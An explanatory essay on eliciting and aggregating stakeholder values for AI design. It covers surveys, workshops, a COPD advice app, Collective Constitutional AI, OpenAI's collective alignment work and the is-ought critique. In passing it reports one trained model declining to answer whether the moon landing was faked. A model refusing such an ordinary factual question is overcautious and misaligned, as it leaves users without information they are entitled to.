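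The group result may change much less. If 60% of people usually prefer the first option, about 57% will choose it on any given day (0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15). Random changes mostly cancel out, although they make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. Unstable answers are a greater problem for an AI system that adapts to one person's values than for a survey of the whole population.

The kidney study used one kind of decision over a short period, so its figures may not apply to self-driving cars or drones. But it suggests a useful test, which is to repeat a survey with some of the same people before concluding that the survey and a meeting give different results. If 25% of them change their answers anyway, a 25% difference between the survey and the meeting needs no further explanation. Unstable answers are also worth investigating, because a person who hesitates may care strongly about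 both values.

### Do AI developers and the public want the same things?

Differences between people matter more when a system's builders rely on their own judgement of what everyone wants. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed 743 people chosen to resemble the US population, 755 crowdworkers and 175 people who work on AI. After removing participants who failed more than one attention check, they had 516, 607 and 140 left.

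Each person answered three kinds of question. First they chose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems in general. They then rated the importance of individual values in particular situations, such as diagnosing a disease, deciding on a loan, matching advertisements to viewers or recommending films. Finally, they chose between two conflicting values, for example by deciding whether developers should collect more sensitive data to make a system more accurate.

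In the first task, 76% of the public sample chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers made similar choices, except that fewer chose accountability. AI practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

Practitioners chose fairness as one of their five values more often than the public did, but in the second task they rated it slightly less important than the public did, along with most of the other values. Both results can be true because choosing five values shows which ones a person puts ahead of the others, while a rating shows how strongly they say they feel about each. Practitioners gave lower ratings in general but still tended to put fairness near the top. A study that used only one of these tasks could have reported that practitioners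 cared more about fairness than the public or that they cared less, depending on the task.

People's priorities also depended on the situation. When fairness conflicted with performance, participants tended to favour performance for medical diagnosis and film recommendations, and fairness for loans and advertising. The public sample was almost evenly split overall, but that average hides these differences. Participants preferred privacy to performance in every situation, so a designer could apply the privacy result more widely than the fairness result, at least among Americans.

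Some of the difference between practitioners and the public came from the practitioners' politics and demographics. Of the practitioners, 52% described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the public sample, and liberals gave fairness a higher priority. Jakesch and colleagues calculated that this accounted for about 27% of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness. The smaller shares of women and black people among the practitioners accounted for about 15% of their lower ratings overall. A more diverse team might come closer to the public's views, but much of the difference would probably remain.

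The practitioner sample is also less reliable than the public one. Most of its members answered an open call on Twitter, and the rest came from mailing lists at one large technology company. The researchers relied on people's own descriptions of their work. People who respond to a tweet about responsible AI probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) adds that the survey reveals little about how people reason or why they put one value before another.

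### When is agreement convincing?

Agreement between methods is more convincing when they are unlikely to share the same mistake, so many similar surveys may provide less support than they seem to. *Empirical evidence of bias in public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* reviewed 91 surveys and found that only 10% included people with disabilities and 20% included racial minorities. Half of the studies presented their questionnaires, and the reviewers judged most of these to be biased, for instance because of leading questions. Dozens of such surveys could find that people want to keep a steering wheel and still miss the views of blind people who want a car that doesn't need one.

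Methods can also agree because one uses another's results. The Australian survey offered participants only the features that came out of the earlier meeting, so it can't independently confirm that the meeting found the right values. The participants' written explanations are better evidence, since people could give reasons that nobody had suggested.

Agreement between methods matters less for identifying values than for ranking them. A real concern belongs on the list of values even if it appears in only one forum post and no survey. Designers should combine the lists from all their sources and remove a value only when they have reason to think it came from a misunderstanding. If they kept only the values that appear in every source, they would lose the ones that the extra sources were added to find.

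### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

A disagreement is easiest to interpret when researchers change one thing at a time, as several of these studies tried to do.

| Study | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chng and colleagues | Questions and country | Format |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Questionnaire | Group of people |
| Australian survey | People | Direct question or design task |
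| Kidney study | People and questions | Day |

In most comparisons, several things differ at once. The experts in the Dutch study of autonomous weapons preferred the options in which a person decided whether to attack, while most of the Australians left human-assisted decisions out of their drone's features. Experts and the public may value human control differently, but these two groups also did different tasks. The Dutch experts ranked complete courses of action without a budget, and the Australians bought features with a limited one. The groups also considered different machines in different situations. To find out how much of the difference comes from the people, researchers would have to give the public the experts' ranking task or give the experts the public's budget.

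Timing is another possible cause. The Australian survey ran from March to May 2023, about a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A few participants mentioned the war in their explanations, and one chose emergency communications partly because of it. Repeating the survey in a quieter period would show whether people still gave emergency communications the same priority. If they didn't, both surveys could still be accurate, but designers of a drone that will be used for 20 years should be wary of relying on either one alone.

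Some disagreements remain after researchers have allowed for all this. Patients and doctors might answer the same question about the COPD app several times, with the same information, and still prefer different thresholds. In that case they probably disagree about what matters, which is one of the most useful things the designers could learn.

### Finding values first, then ranking them

It makes sense to start with sources that give people the most freedom in what they say, such as posts, documents and open interviews. Truck drivers, for example, are hard to interview because they are often on the road, so researchers have read the largest American trucking forum to find out what they think of self-driving trucks. Designers can then use meetings to learn what people mean by each concern and to develop realistic options.

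A representative sample can later rank those options by choosing between them. For the COPD app, the designers could ask people to choose between a threshold that misses two flare-ups in 100 and causes 300 unneeded visits, and one that misses five and causes 100. Asking whether safety matters more than pressure on healthcare would be too vague. The designers could also vary the numbers between participants to see how many extra visits people would accept to avoid one missed flare-up.

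A survey with a representative sample can still exclude people through its design. The Australian researchers acknowledged that their survey may not have suited blind people, and they tried unsuccessfully to discuss it with neurodiverse people and Indigenous groups. Researchers also need to interview people who can't use the online task, even if there are too few of them to change the percentages.

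The ranking task should also allow written explanations, because people may interpret an option differently from its designers. If many patients choose the lower threshold and explain that they are afraid of being alone at night, a different threshold may not address their concern. The designers then need to return to interviews or meetings to find out what those patients want before asking anyone to rank the options again.

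## How do the findings become requirements or rules for a system?

A developer given a list of values such as "privacy, autonomy, well-being" still doesn't know what to build. In *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework*, Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2024) point out that developers often can't use the results of design workshops without further translation, which they may see as a burden on top of their normal work. For chatbots, the researchers suggest that developers and stakeholders together produce documents that the developers can work from directly. Whoever translates the values has a lot of influence, because two designers can build very different systems from the same list.

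### From a value to a requirement

The value hierarchy shows how designers translate values into norms and norms into design requirements. Ibo van de Poel, the philosopher who devised it, adds in *Design for values* (2024) that designers first have to decide what a value means. For example, he finds three meanings of privacy in the literature, each of which leads to a different health app.

| What privacy means | Norm | Design requirement |
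|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Others should know as little as possible about the patient | Collect only necessary data, store it anonymously if possible and delete it after some time |
| Control | Patients decide what they share, with whom and why | Record each patient's choices and let her change them later |
| Contextual integrity | Data goes only where people find it fitting, such as to a doctor but not an employer | Build rules about who may receive which data into the app |

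Suppose the designers of the COPD app choose control. One norm could be that nobody sees a patient's readings without her consent, and another that she can withdraw it. These norms might then become requirements that a tester can check: sharing is off until she turns it on, she can decide separately whether to share with her doctor, her relatives and researchers, and the app stops sending new readings within a minute after she withdraws consent.

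Patients who care equally about privacy could still object at every step. One may reject control as the meaning of privacy because she expects her clinic to pressure her into agreeing, and would rather the data never left her phone. Another may accept control but want an exception to the first norm, so that if her oxygen level becomes dangerously low, the app alerts her doctor without asking. A third may accept both norms but want a single switch, because answering questions tires her when she is short of breath.

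Van de Poel distinguishes disputes about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, what it means and what it requires in a particular design. It helps to know which kind a dispute is, because a usability test might settle the argument about the switch but would not address the patient's wish to keep her data on her phone.

Designers can also read the hierarchy upwards by asking what each requirement is for. Delft Design for Values (2018) cites chicken farming, an example van de Poel used in a lecture. A minimum floor area per hen, for instance, serves the norm that hens should have room to move, which in turn serves animal welfare. If nobody can say what a requirement is for, the designers may be keeping it out of habit. A value with no requirements beneath it has no effect on the design, even if workshop participants mentioned it often.

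### Dams, flows and weights

Requirements often conflict. A lighter car, for example, uses less energy but is harder to fit with safety features such as airbags. Designers can weigh the two values against each other, set a minimum for each, look for another acceptable way to meet one of them, or invent something that avoids the conflict.

When stakeholders disagree, designers can look for value flows and value dams. A value flow is a feature that most or all stakeholders want, and designers should usually include it. A value dam is a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose, and designers should avoid it.

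| Feature | Want it | Strongly oppose it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly chart of symptoms | 17 | 0 | Flow |
| Automatic alerts to a relative | 14 | 4 | Both |
| Sharing readings with an insurer | 3 | 11 | Dam |

A simple majority vote would approve the alerts, whereas the four objections lead the designers to look for an alternative, such as letting each patient decide whether to turn the alerts on. But the designers have to choose how many objections count as a dam. If one is enough, a single doctor who dislikes scrutiny could block a log of who has opened patients' files. People who never saw the list of features also can't object to any of them.

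The best-worst method, which Jafar Rezaei published in 2015, gives values numerical weights. A person picks the most and least important values, then rates on a scale from 1 to 9 how much more important the top value is than each of the others, and how much more important each of the others is than the bottom one. Ten values require 17 comparisons, rather than the 45 needed to compare every pair.

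Suppose a patient considers well-being most important and pressure on healthcare least important. She rates well-being 2 times as important as autonomy and 6 times as important as pressure on healthcare, and she rates autonomy 3 times as important as pressure on healthcare. Her answers are consistent because 2 × 3 = 6, and they give weights of 0.6 for well-being, 0.3 for autonomy and 0.1 for pressure on healthcare.

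If she had answered 4 instead of 3, no set of weights would fit all her answers. In one common version of the method, software then looks for weights that add up to 1 and make the largest of these gaps as small as possible:

|weight of best − rating × weight of other|

|weight of other − rating × weight of worst|

The weights become 0.59, 0.32 and 0.09, and the largest remaining gap, about 0.05, indicates how inconsistent she was.

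These numbers are easy to put into a computer model, but Ziegfeld and colleagues object that many ranking methods reveal little about people's reasons. The weights also ignore how much is at stake, even though the patient might well accept a slightly worse night to save a hundred appointments. And if designers add up weighted scores, a large gain in well-being can outweigh the harm of leaking everyone's medical data. It would be safer to first remove the options that hit a value dam, then use weights only to choose among the rest.

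### From a workshop to the advice of a health app

Ziegfeld and colleagues tried to turn values into rules for the COPD app. They began with a focus group of a general practitioner, a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two patients, who described dilemmas they had faced in COPD care. The researchers used these accounts to create two fictional characters with different opinions and three value scenarios about responsibility.

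Three colleagues at the institute then tried out the two-hour identification workshop. They wrote alone for five minutes before sharing their thoughts, so that the most outspoken person would not set the direction. For each scenario, the facilitator asked how the app should behave and why. The researchers later sorted the answers under the ten values.

For the specification workshop, the researchers selected three of these values: patient autonomy, patient well-being and pressure on healthcare. They used the literature to break each one down into measurable factors, such as pain or social support. They also reduced the app's advice to three options: care at home without medication, self-treatment with medication, and contacting a healthcare professional that day.

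The participants were a pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who had COPD. Each chose the factors that mattered most, and the group then agreed on three. They placed the three factors along an arrow on a game board, with wider gaps for larger differences in importance. Each factor had a five-point scale, and participants put coloured poker chips on every point to show which advice would be acceptable there.

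They also considered how the factors combined. In an earlier trial, for example, participants had decided that moderate pain usually called for medication, but that a patient who wasn't following her treatment should see a doctor. The group in the main workshop agreed on a general rule that when factors led to different advice, the app should give the most cautious advice.

If three factors each independently trigger a referral to a doctor on 10% of days, this rule will produce referrals on 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of days, and every factor the designers add will increase that number. The group also agreed that the app should ignore staff shortages. Pressure on healthcare was one of the three values the workshop started with, but it had little influence on the rules. Someone who had been unable to get an appointment might have argued for that value more strongly.

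The paper is also unclear about which factors the group included, and a programmer would need to know this. It first lists the group's three factors as shortness of breath, lifestyle and keeping to treatment, but later states that the group left out lifestyle because it overlapped with keeping to treatment.

The researchers wanted to use the results in a "moral model", a computer model that would keep the app's advice within the limits stakeholders had accepted. The model would have to predict how each piece of advice affects factors such as pain and stress, and how those factors affect the values. The researchers have not worked out how to do this. The effects vary between patients and can reverse over time, since a patient who treats herself at home may feel independent at first and abandoned later. It is also unclear how to turn people's reasons into numbers, or how to combine the priorities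 of patients and insurers.

A pilot with three people can show that the exercise is workable and produces rules specific enough for others to criticise, but not whether three other professionals would put the chips in the same places. Running the same workshop with several groups would test this with fairly few resources, and ought to happen before anyone builds the model.

### Writing a constitution with the public

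Nearly everyone is a stakeholder in a general-purpose language model, so its developers can't settle each piece of advice in a stakeholder meeting. But they can write general rules in ordinary language. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, these rules form a "constitution". The model first learns from answers revised to fit the constitution. Then a model, instead of human raters, chooses which of two answers fits the constitution better. Anyone can read and dispute a published constitution, unlike the raters' reasons.

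In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used this method to train a model on principles from the public. They recruited 1,002 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, though the survey company's data did not allow them to balance the sample by race. They included only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because trials without this filter had produced poor data.

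Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they removed a demand that the AI report illegal activity, because a constitution alone can't give a model the means to do so.

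To choose between the remaining statements, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups that voted alike. They then multiplied the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree with a statement:

group-aware consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. If 98% of A and 70% of B support a statement, it has 89% support overall but a score of 0.69. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and ranks higher, although fewer people support it. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement in this example would qualify.

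*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because the chosen principles govern the model even for users who rejected them. The scoring gives some protection to a minority that votes as a bloc, but much less to one whose members are spread across both groups, such as disabled people who disagree with everyone else about one statement and with each other about the rest.

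The researchers also decided the final wording. They merged similar statements and turned each one into an instruction for comparing answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Any polite answer satisfies the original statement, but the new version favours the more respectful of two polite answers, even if the other is more useful. The constitution also has no rule for resolving conflicts between principles.

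About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the researchers started the voting with 21 statements of their own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. They thought these were unlikely to have made much difference among 275 statements. But some of the seven reappear almost word for word in the public constitution, including those against threatening behaviour and against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty.

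### What changed in the model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two performed almost equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which only the public constitution mentions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer.

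Human raters found the models about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher, which means it would win about 53% of comparisons. The researchers describe the difference as only just significant. In the paper's table, the same score appears as "harmfulness", so it is slightly uncertain which model raters found less harmful.

The experiment shows that changing the constitution can change the model, but not that the model follows what the public wrote. The researchers had no direct way to measure this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle. The experiment also can't show that public involvement reduced the bias, because a constitution written by Anthropic's staff with the same emphasis on impartiality and disability might have had the same effect.

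### Starting from answers instead of principles

People may agree on a principle and still disagree about the answers it should produce, so for *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four possible answers to each of a series of prompts it had selected and explain their choices. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English.

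A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This figure probably overstates how well the document matches people's views, because the ranking model had already learned from human preferences. Having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the document.

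Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It did not adopt proposals for more political content tailored to particular people, because of the risk of mass manipulation, and it postponed allowing erotica for adults until it had better safeguards. Many participants had supported both changes.

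OpenAI may have good reasons to overrule participants here, since people who rank single answers don't see what happens when millions of people receive tailored propaganda. But OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure that the changes it did adopt were what they meant. It could easily have checked. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) showed two complete constitutions produced by algorithms to 51 people, and individual principles from them to another 50. It asked the first group which constitution they preferred for themselves and which they preferred for governing AI for the US population.

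OpenAI's participants had also rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt and written some of their own. In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts in *CoVal*. They also used language models and human reviewers to produce a shorter version with at most four popular, compatible criteria per prompt.

Removing conflicts between criteria can remove the most important question about how a model should respond. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants on average favoured stating a clear moral objection, but they also favoured a neutral, non-judgmental tone, which is hard to combine with one. The short version omits both preferences and keeps four criteria, under which the model should warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention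 the business case for women leaders and not encourage men-only advertising. A developer who read only these criteria would not know about the conflict.

In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the group's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs, so the criteria predict the group's preferences better than an individual's. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

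### Letting participants define the criteria

Participants had more control over the wording in a much smaller exercise. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worked with 11 students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 15 professionals from India to develop criteria for judging an AI history tutor. Participants learned the method with examples from another subject, chatted with the tutor, and labelled the values they saw in its answers. Six of the students and 12 of the professionals then met in separate groups to agree on criteria and define them.

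A short answer about Thanksgiving received labels ranging from "factual" to "racially biased". Both groups used the word "bias", but the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the students were more concerned with race and cultural framing. A researcher who merged the labels without asking participants what they meant, as happens in many larger exercises, would have lost this difference.

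The students settled on six criteria and the Indian group on 11. Some were similar, such as empathy and adjusting the difficulty to the reader. Only the Indian group wanted the tutor to reflect different schools of thought and to challenge questions based on a false premise. The groups didn't specify how much empathy or complexity was right, so a developer would have to ask them again before training a model. Soni and colleagues did not train one, and they don't present the lists as the views of Americans or Indians. Both groups had too many men, and some Indian participants felt they had too little time to reach agreement. The researchers suggest that future studies recruit people with a stake in the tutor, such as teachers and students.

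### When the findings go out of date

By the time OpenAI published its 2025 results, it had changed how its models handled safety, so some of the answers people had ranked no longer reflected its latest models. Values can change too, and van de Poel distinguishes five ways this can happen, all of which could affect the COPD app.

Patients may start to care about something new, such as the energy AI uses. A familiar value may become relevant because of an unexpected effect, such as relatives using the app to check up on a patient. Priorities may shift, as when a pandemic makes it dangerous to visit the doctor. A value may take on a new meaning, as privacy did when people encountered Google Glass. Or a value may stay the same while its requirements change, for example when a new inhaler makes it safe to treat more flare-ups at home.

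Designers therefore need to keep monitoring a system after its release. Topic models can trace which values people write about over time, but complaints and repeated interviews are more likely to reveal why a particular rule no longer works. Van de Poel's work on design for value change also recommends making systems adaptable, flexible enough for different uses, and robust enough to remain acceptable when values shift. The COPD app could store its threshold as a setting that a clinic can change, and its designers could keep the value hierarchy on file to see which requirements depend on an outdated norm. But a hospital short of money could then raise the threshold to save on appointments, so the designers also have to decide who may change it and who must be told about the change.

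A language model's rules are easier to edit than its behaviour, because the developer usually has to retrain the model before a change takes full effect. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024 and announced a major update in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document with a process for changing individual parts.

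*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more open process for national AI models, with Denmark as the example. Citizens could suggest or challenge rules, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide. The constitution would give each rule's source and mark the rule as settled, contested or deliberately left open. It would include the minority's version of a contested rule next to the main one, so that a later committee could adopt it. Including both versions would have preserved the conflict that the short version of CoVal left out. However, the committee would record only disagreements tied to a particular group, so the scattered objectors who are overlooked in Polis could again be left out.

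The researchers tested the process only in a simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. It usually kept harmful rules to a tenth of the constitution or less, even when 55% of citizens were trying to add them. However, the simulation assumed that every developer was honest, which makes this result less reassuring. The process became almost impossible to corrupt when developers held three quarters of the seats, but that would leave citizens with little power.

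In the simulation, the committee also fell behind even when every citizen was honest. It could deal with 20 items per round, but citizens alone proposed 20 new rules each round, and challenges to old rules added to the workload. At the end, an average of 465 suggestions and challenges were still waiting, and only 77% of the harmless rules that people had proposed were in the constitution.

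## Does knowing what people value tell designers what they ought to build?

Suppose the designers of the COPD app run a careful, representative survey and find that 70% of patients think non-smokers should get appointments before smokers with the same symptoms. The designers have learned something about patients, but they don't yet know whether the app should send smokers to the back of the queue. To get from the survey to the design, they would have to argue like this:

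1. Most patients think non-smokers should come first.
2. The app should do what most patients think is right.
3. Therefore, the app should put non-smokers first.

The survey supports only the first step. Asking patients whether the app should follow the majority wouldn't support the second, because their answer would be another fact about patients, and the designers would still need a reason to act on it. Philosophers usually trace this gap between "is" and "ought" to David Hume, who complained in the 18th century that moral writers moved from one to the other without explanation.

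Surveys are still useful despite this gap. If the designers already accept that the app shouldn't frighten people without good reason, they need to find out what frightens people. But deciding what to build also requires a moral claim, which the designers should be able to state and defend.

### Moral values and mere preferences

In her 2011 article *What Values in Design?*, the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argues that value sensitive design tacitly assumes designers will know what to do once they know what stakeholders value. She calls this the naturalistic fallacy, a term G. E. Moore coined for the related mistake of defining "good" as some natural property such as pleasantness.

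Friedman and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that facts do not logically entail values, but added that values depend substantively on people's interests and desires within a culture. Manders-Huits thinks this second claim turns values into a matter for sociology. A more charitable reading is that Friedman and colleagues were explaining where values come from and left open what justifies them. Manders-Huits's criticism of the practice is harder to answer, because a team that builds whatever its stakeholders favour treats their views as reason enough to build it.

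Her main example is an online system that advises patients with aneurysms, dangerous bulges in a blood vessel. Patients fill in a questionnaire, but they can't see how the system reaches its advice or what the alternatives are. Suppose many patients say the system threatens their autonomy. They may be mistaken about how it works, or they may mean different things by autonomy. Even if they are right, the designers still have to decide how much autonomy matters compared with, say, protecting patients' data.

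Manders-Huits also discusses the land use and transport simulation in which Friedman and colleagues tried to treat different concerns even-handedly. Users could choose indicators that reflected their own values. She praises this, but sees nothing in the method that separates moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims".

*Value-sensitive design and global digital health* gives morning tea and a walk in the woods as examples of what can end up on a list of values. It suggests that moral values are the ones that override others, while the rest, such as cost and user satisfaction, can only be factors in a trade-off. But designers have to know which values should override others before they can apply this test. A walk in the woods may also be what independence means to someone with COPD, so designers would do better to ask why the walk matters to that person than to cross it off the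 list.

### Choosing an ethical theory

Manders-Huits wants each project to state its ethical theory, its moral aims and whose views it will consider. She would also include a "values advocate" in the design team to question its choices. She asks who would decide between conflicting values without such a theory. If a majority of stakeholders decided, a minority such as smokers would lose. Getting engineers to use a theory is harder than stating one. Manders-Huits and Michael Zimmer each tried to bring values into the work of technical design teams, and they describe the results as discouraging.

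According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, the founders of value sensitive design did not choose an ethical theory because they regard moral discourse as "rife with disagreement". They offer their list of values as a starting point. They were at first vaguely open to the idea that some values are universal, later became certain of it, and now decline to give a definite answer.

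Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) argue in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* that the dispute about universal values matters less than it seems. Even if everyone held a value, it would not follow that they should hold it. Like Manders-Huits, Jacobs and Huldtgren want designers to adopt an ethical theory, but they are more specific about what kind.

Jacobs and Huldtgren think that grand principles, such as producing the greatest total happiness, are too abstract to settle a particular design. Reasoning from one case to another is more concrete, but it depends on a principle that makes the cases alike, which people often leave unstated. They therefore recommend mid-level theories, such as the four principles widely used in medical ethics: respecting autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and being just. Each principle is binding unless an equal or stronger one conflicts with it.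 People who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often agree on principles at this level, which helps a team of doctors, programmers and patients.

To apply a principle, designers specify who must do what, when and how. For the COPD app, they might specify justice as "patients with the same medical need get the same priority". The app could then use information about smoking if smoking predicted flare-ups, but not to punish patients for smoking. This rule protects smokers even if 70% of patients would vote against them.

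Someone else could specify justice differently, for instance as requiring people to bear the consequences of risks they choose. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge that people who share the same principles can specify and balance them in very different ways. They also leave designers free to choose their ethical theory, so a team could pick the one that permits what it already wanted to build. Naming the theory at the start makes such a choice easier to notice but doesn't prevent it.

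Other researchers have built a particular ethical theory into the method. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes Aimee van Wynsberghe's version for healthcare robots, which is based on the ethics of care. Designers apply its four moral elements (attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness) to a particular task, such as lifting a patient in a nursing home. According to the paper, this approach seems to assume that enough context will resolve any conflict. Context may not be enough, for example, when a robot that responds to every call leaves a nurse with fewer reasons to visit.

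### Can a vote, a right or reflection close the gap?

Defenders of public involvement can reply that people are entitled to a say in decisions that affect them, even when they are wrong. On this view, designers should follow a fair public decision for much the same reason a government should accept losing an election. Because this is a moral argument, it supplies the missing step from what people value to what designers ought to build.

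But designers rarely collect values through anything like an election. Nobody elected the three people in a workshop, and many consultations give participants no power over the result. Democracies also limit what a majority may do, particularly to a minority that bears most of the burden. For example, non-smokers would lose nothing by voting to delay smokers' appointments.

Human rights offer one such limit. Aizenberg and van den Hoven start from dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity, four values in the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Stakeholders work out what these values require of a particular system, but they don't vote on whether to respect them. The requirements can go further than the law. To make dignity less vague, Aizenberg and van den Hoven draw on an account of three ways to violate it: humiliating people, treating them merely as a means, and rejecting what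 they have to contribute. An app that made smokers wait as a punishment could plausibly count as humiliating them.

They chose the Charter partly because it is the most widely shared set of values among EU countries, and they accept that other societies may choose differently. But wide agreement among governments is also a fact about what people value, so it can't justify the rights by itself. Someone who defends the rights has to explain why dignity matters. Rights also leave most design decisions open. For example, a threshold that misses two flare-ups in 100 and one that misses five may both respect everyone's rights.

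Another approach is to test people's values as well as record them. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* distinguishes social acceptance, which is whether people accept a product, from moral acceptability, which is whether they have good reason to. It recommends that designers also examine stakeholders' values for moral acceptability. One way to do this is reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their general principles and their judgements about particular cases in light of each other until they fit together.

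A facilitator could try this with a patient who wants smokers to wait. If the patient's principle is that people should answer for risks they chose, the facilitator could ask whether it also applies to a skier with a broken leg, or to a man who started smoking at 13. The patient may drop the principle, narrow it, or decide that skiers should wait too. Her answer will be better considered than a survey response, but people can also make their prejudices consistent. Manders-Huits notes that critics find the method unclear, and two thoughtful people who use it may still reach different conclusions.

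### Values that take shape in use

Some researchers doubt what the argument so far has assumed, that patients' values exist before anyone asks about them and that the difficulty is what to do with them. In 2009 Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche warned that designers who start with a list of values tend to see those values everywhere. They preferred to start with people's daily lives, for example by asking people to take photographs and then talk about what they showed.

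In *Values as hypotheses* (2015), JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves go further. They draw on the philosopher John Dewey to argue that a value remains a hypothesis until designers act on it. The COPD team might suppose that respecting autonomy means letting patients choose from all the options. A trial might then show that a patient who can't breathe at three in the morning wants a single clear instruction and feels more in control when she gets one. The team would have learned what autonomy requires in this situation, which the patient might not have been able to tell them beforehand.

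The most detailed version of the argument comes from Boenink and Kudina (2020), in *Values in responsible research and innovation*. They describe an "entity trap", in which values are treated as ready-made things that researchers can collect from documents or people. Nouns such as "privacy" encourage this. Boenink and Kudina prefer to speak of valuing, an activity that happens mostly in routines. Someone who drives to work is continuing a habit, which may have begun because there was no bus, rather than deciding every morning that comfort matters more than sustainability.

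They suggest asking what problem a routine originally solved, how it came about, and how a new technology might upset it. For instance, a clinic may phone its COPD patients every Monday. Staff might explain this as a safety measure, but the calls may have started because one patient lived alone, and many patients may now value the conversation more than the medical check. An app that replaced the calls could improve safety but take away the conversation those patients value.

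If values can change, designers have another way to resolve a conflict besides putting one value first or giving up some of each. Patients and relatives may come to understand privacy differently and find an arrangement that both regard as private, such as an alert that prompts a daughter to phone but doesn't show her the patient's readings.

### What this means for texts and meetings

If Boenink and Kudina are right, a text analyst who counts the word "autonomy" in ten years of patient forums may be combining different meanings in one total. The word might refer to refusing a doctor's advice in early posts and to switching off an app in later ones. Analysts can reduce the problem by keeping the passages they count, recording what the writer was doing at the time, and revising the codebook when a label starts to cover new situations.

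Boenink and Kudina put little trust in political documents and surveys of people's values, because both tend to produce abstract words whose meaning varies from person to person. This criticism fits a survey that asks people to rate "privacy" from 1 to 10, but it seems too harsh on the best text studies, since a forum post about a particular bad night shows fairly well how someone values things in practice.

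Meetings are not neutral either, because focus groups help to form the values that researchers record. A patient who changes her mind during a meeting may have worked out what she thinks by talking. A single meeting before design begins is therefore a weak basis for a product that people will use for years. Designers would do better to let patients try a prototype at home, watch how they use it, and then meet with them again.

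Boenink and Kudina acknowledge that closely studying a practice takes a long time, usually covers few cases and gives researchers more influence over the interpretation. When a technology is new, there may also be no practice to study, though trials and people's hopes and fears can provide some evidence. They recommend their approach as an addition to lists of values and stakeholder meetings, especially where a practice is acceptable but could be better. They think a list of basic values may be more useful where a situation is plainly wrong.

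They also limit their argument to identifying values and don't try to justify those values. If a clinic's staff routinely take men's pain more seriously than women's, that practice also expresses a value, but describing it accurately would not make it right.

### Whose views, measured how and combined how?

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) argues that developers cannot avoid these questions by building an AI system that learns society's values and follows them, because society has no single view to learn. Designers first have to make three decisions, each of which can change the result.

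The first is standing, or whose views count. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its passengers. They may want to travel fast, while everyone else would benefit from lower energy use. One study found that energy use per mile could vary by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. If the car learns only from passengers, nobody else has a say. Children, future generations and animals are harder cases because somebody would have to speak for them.

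Designers must also choose how to measure people's views. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car trained on her driving would learn to speed, while one trained on her answers about how it should drive would learn to save energy. Either method could arguably reveal what she really values. Measuring what she would think after long reflection may not help. Baum mentions the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that it is wrong to have children.

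The last decision designers make is how to combine people's views, which is called aggregation. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from everyone who wrote to it on Twitter, the people who wrote most had the most influence, and they taught it to be obscene. Giving each person one vote might have worked better for Tay, but voting lets a majority override everyone else.

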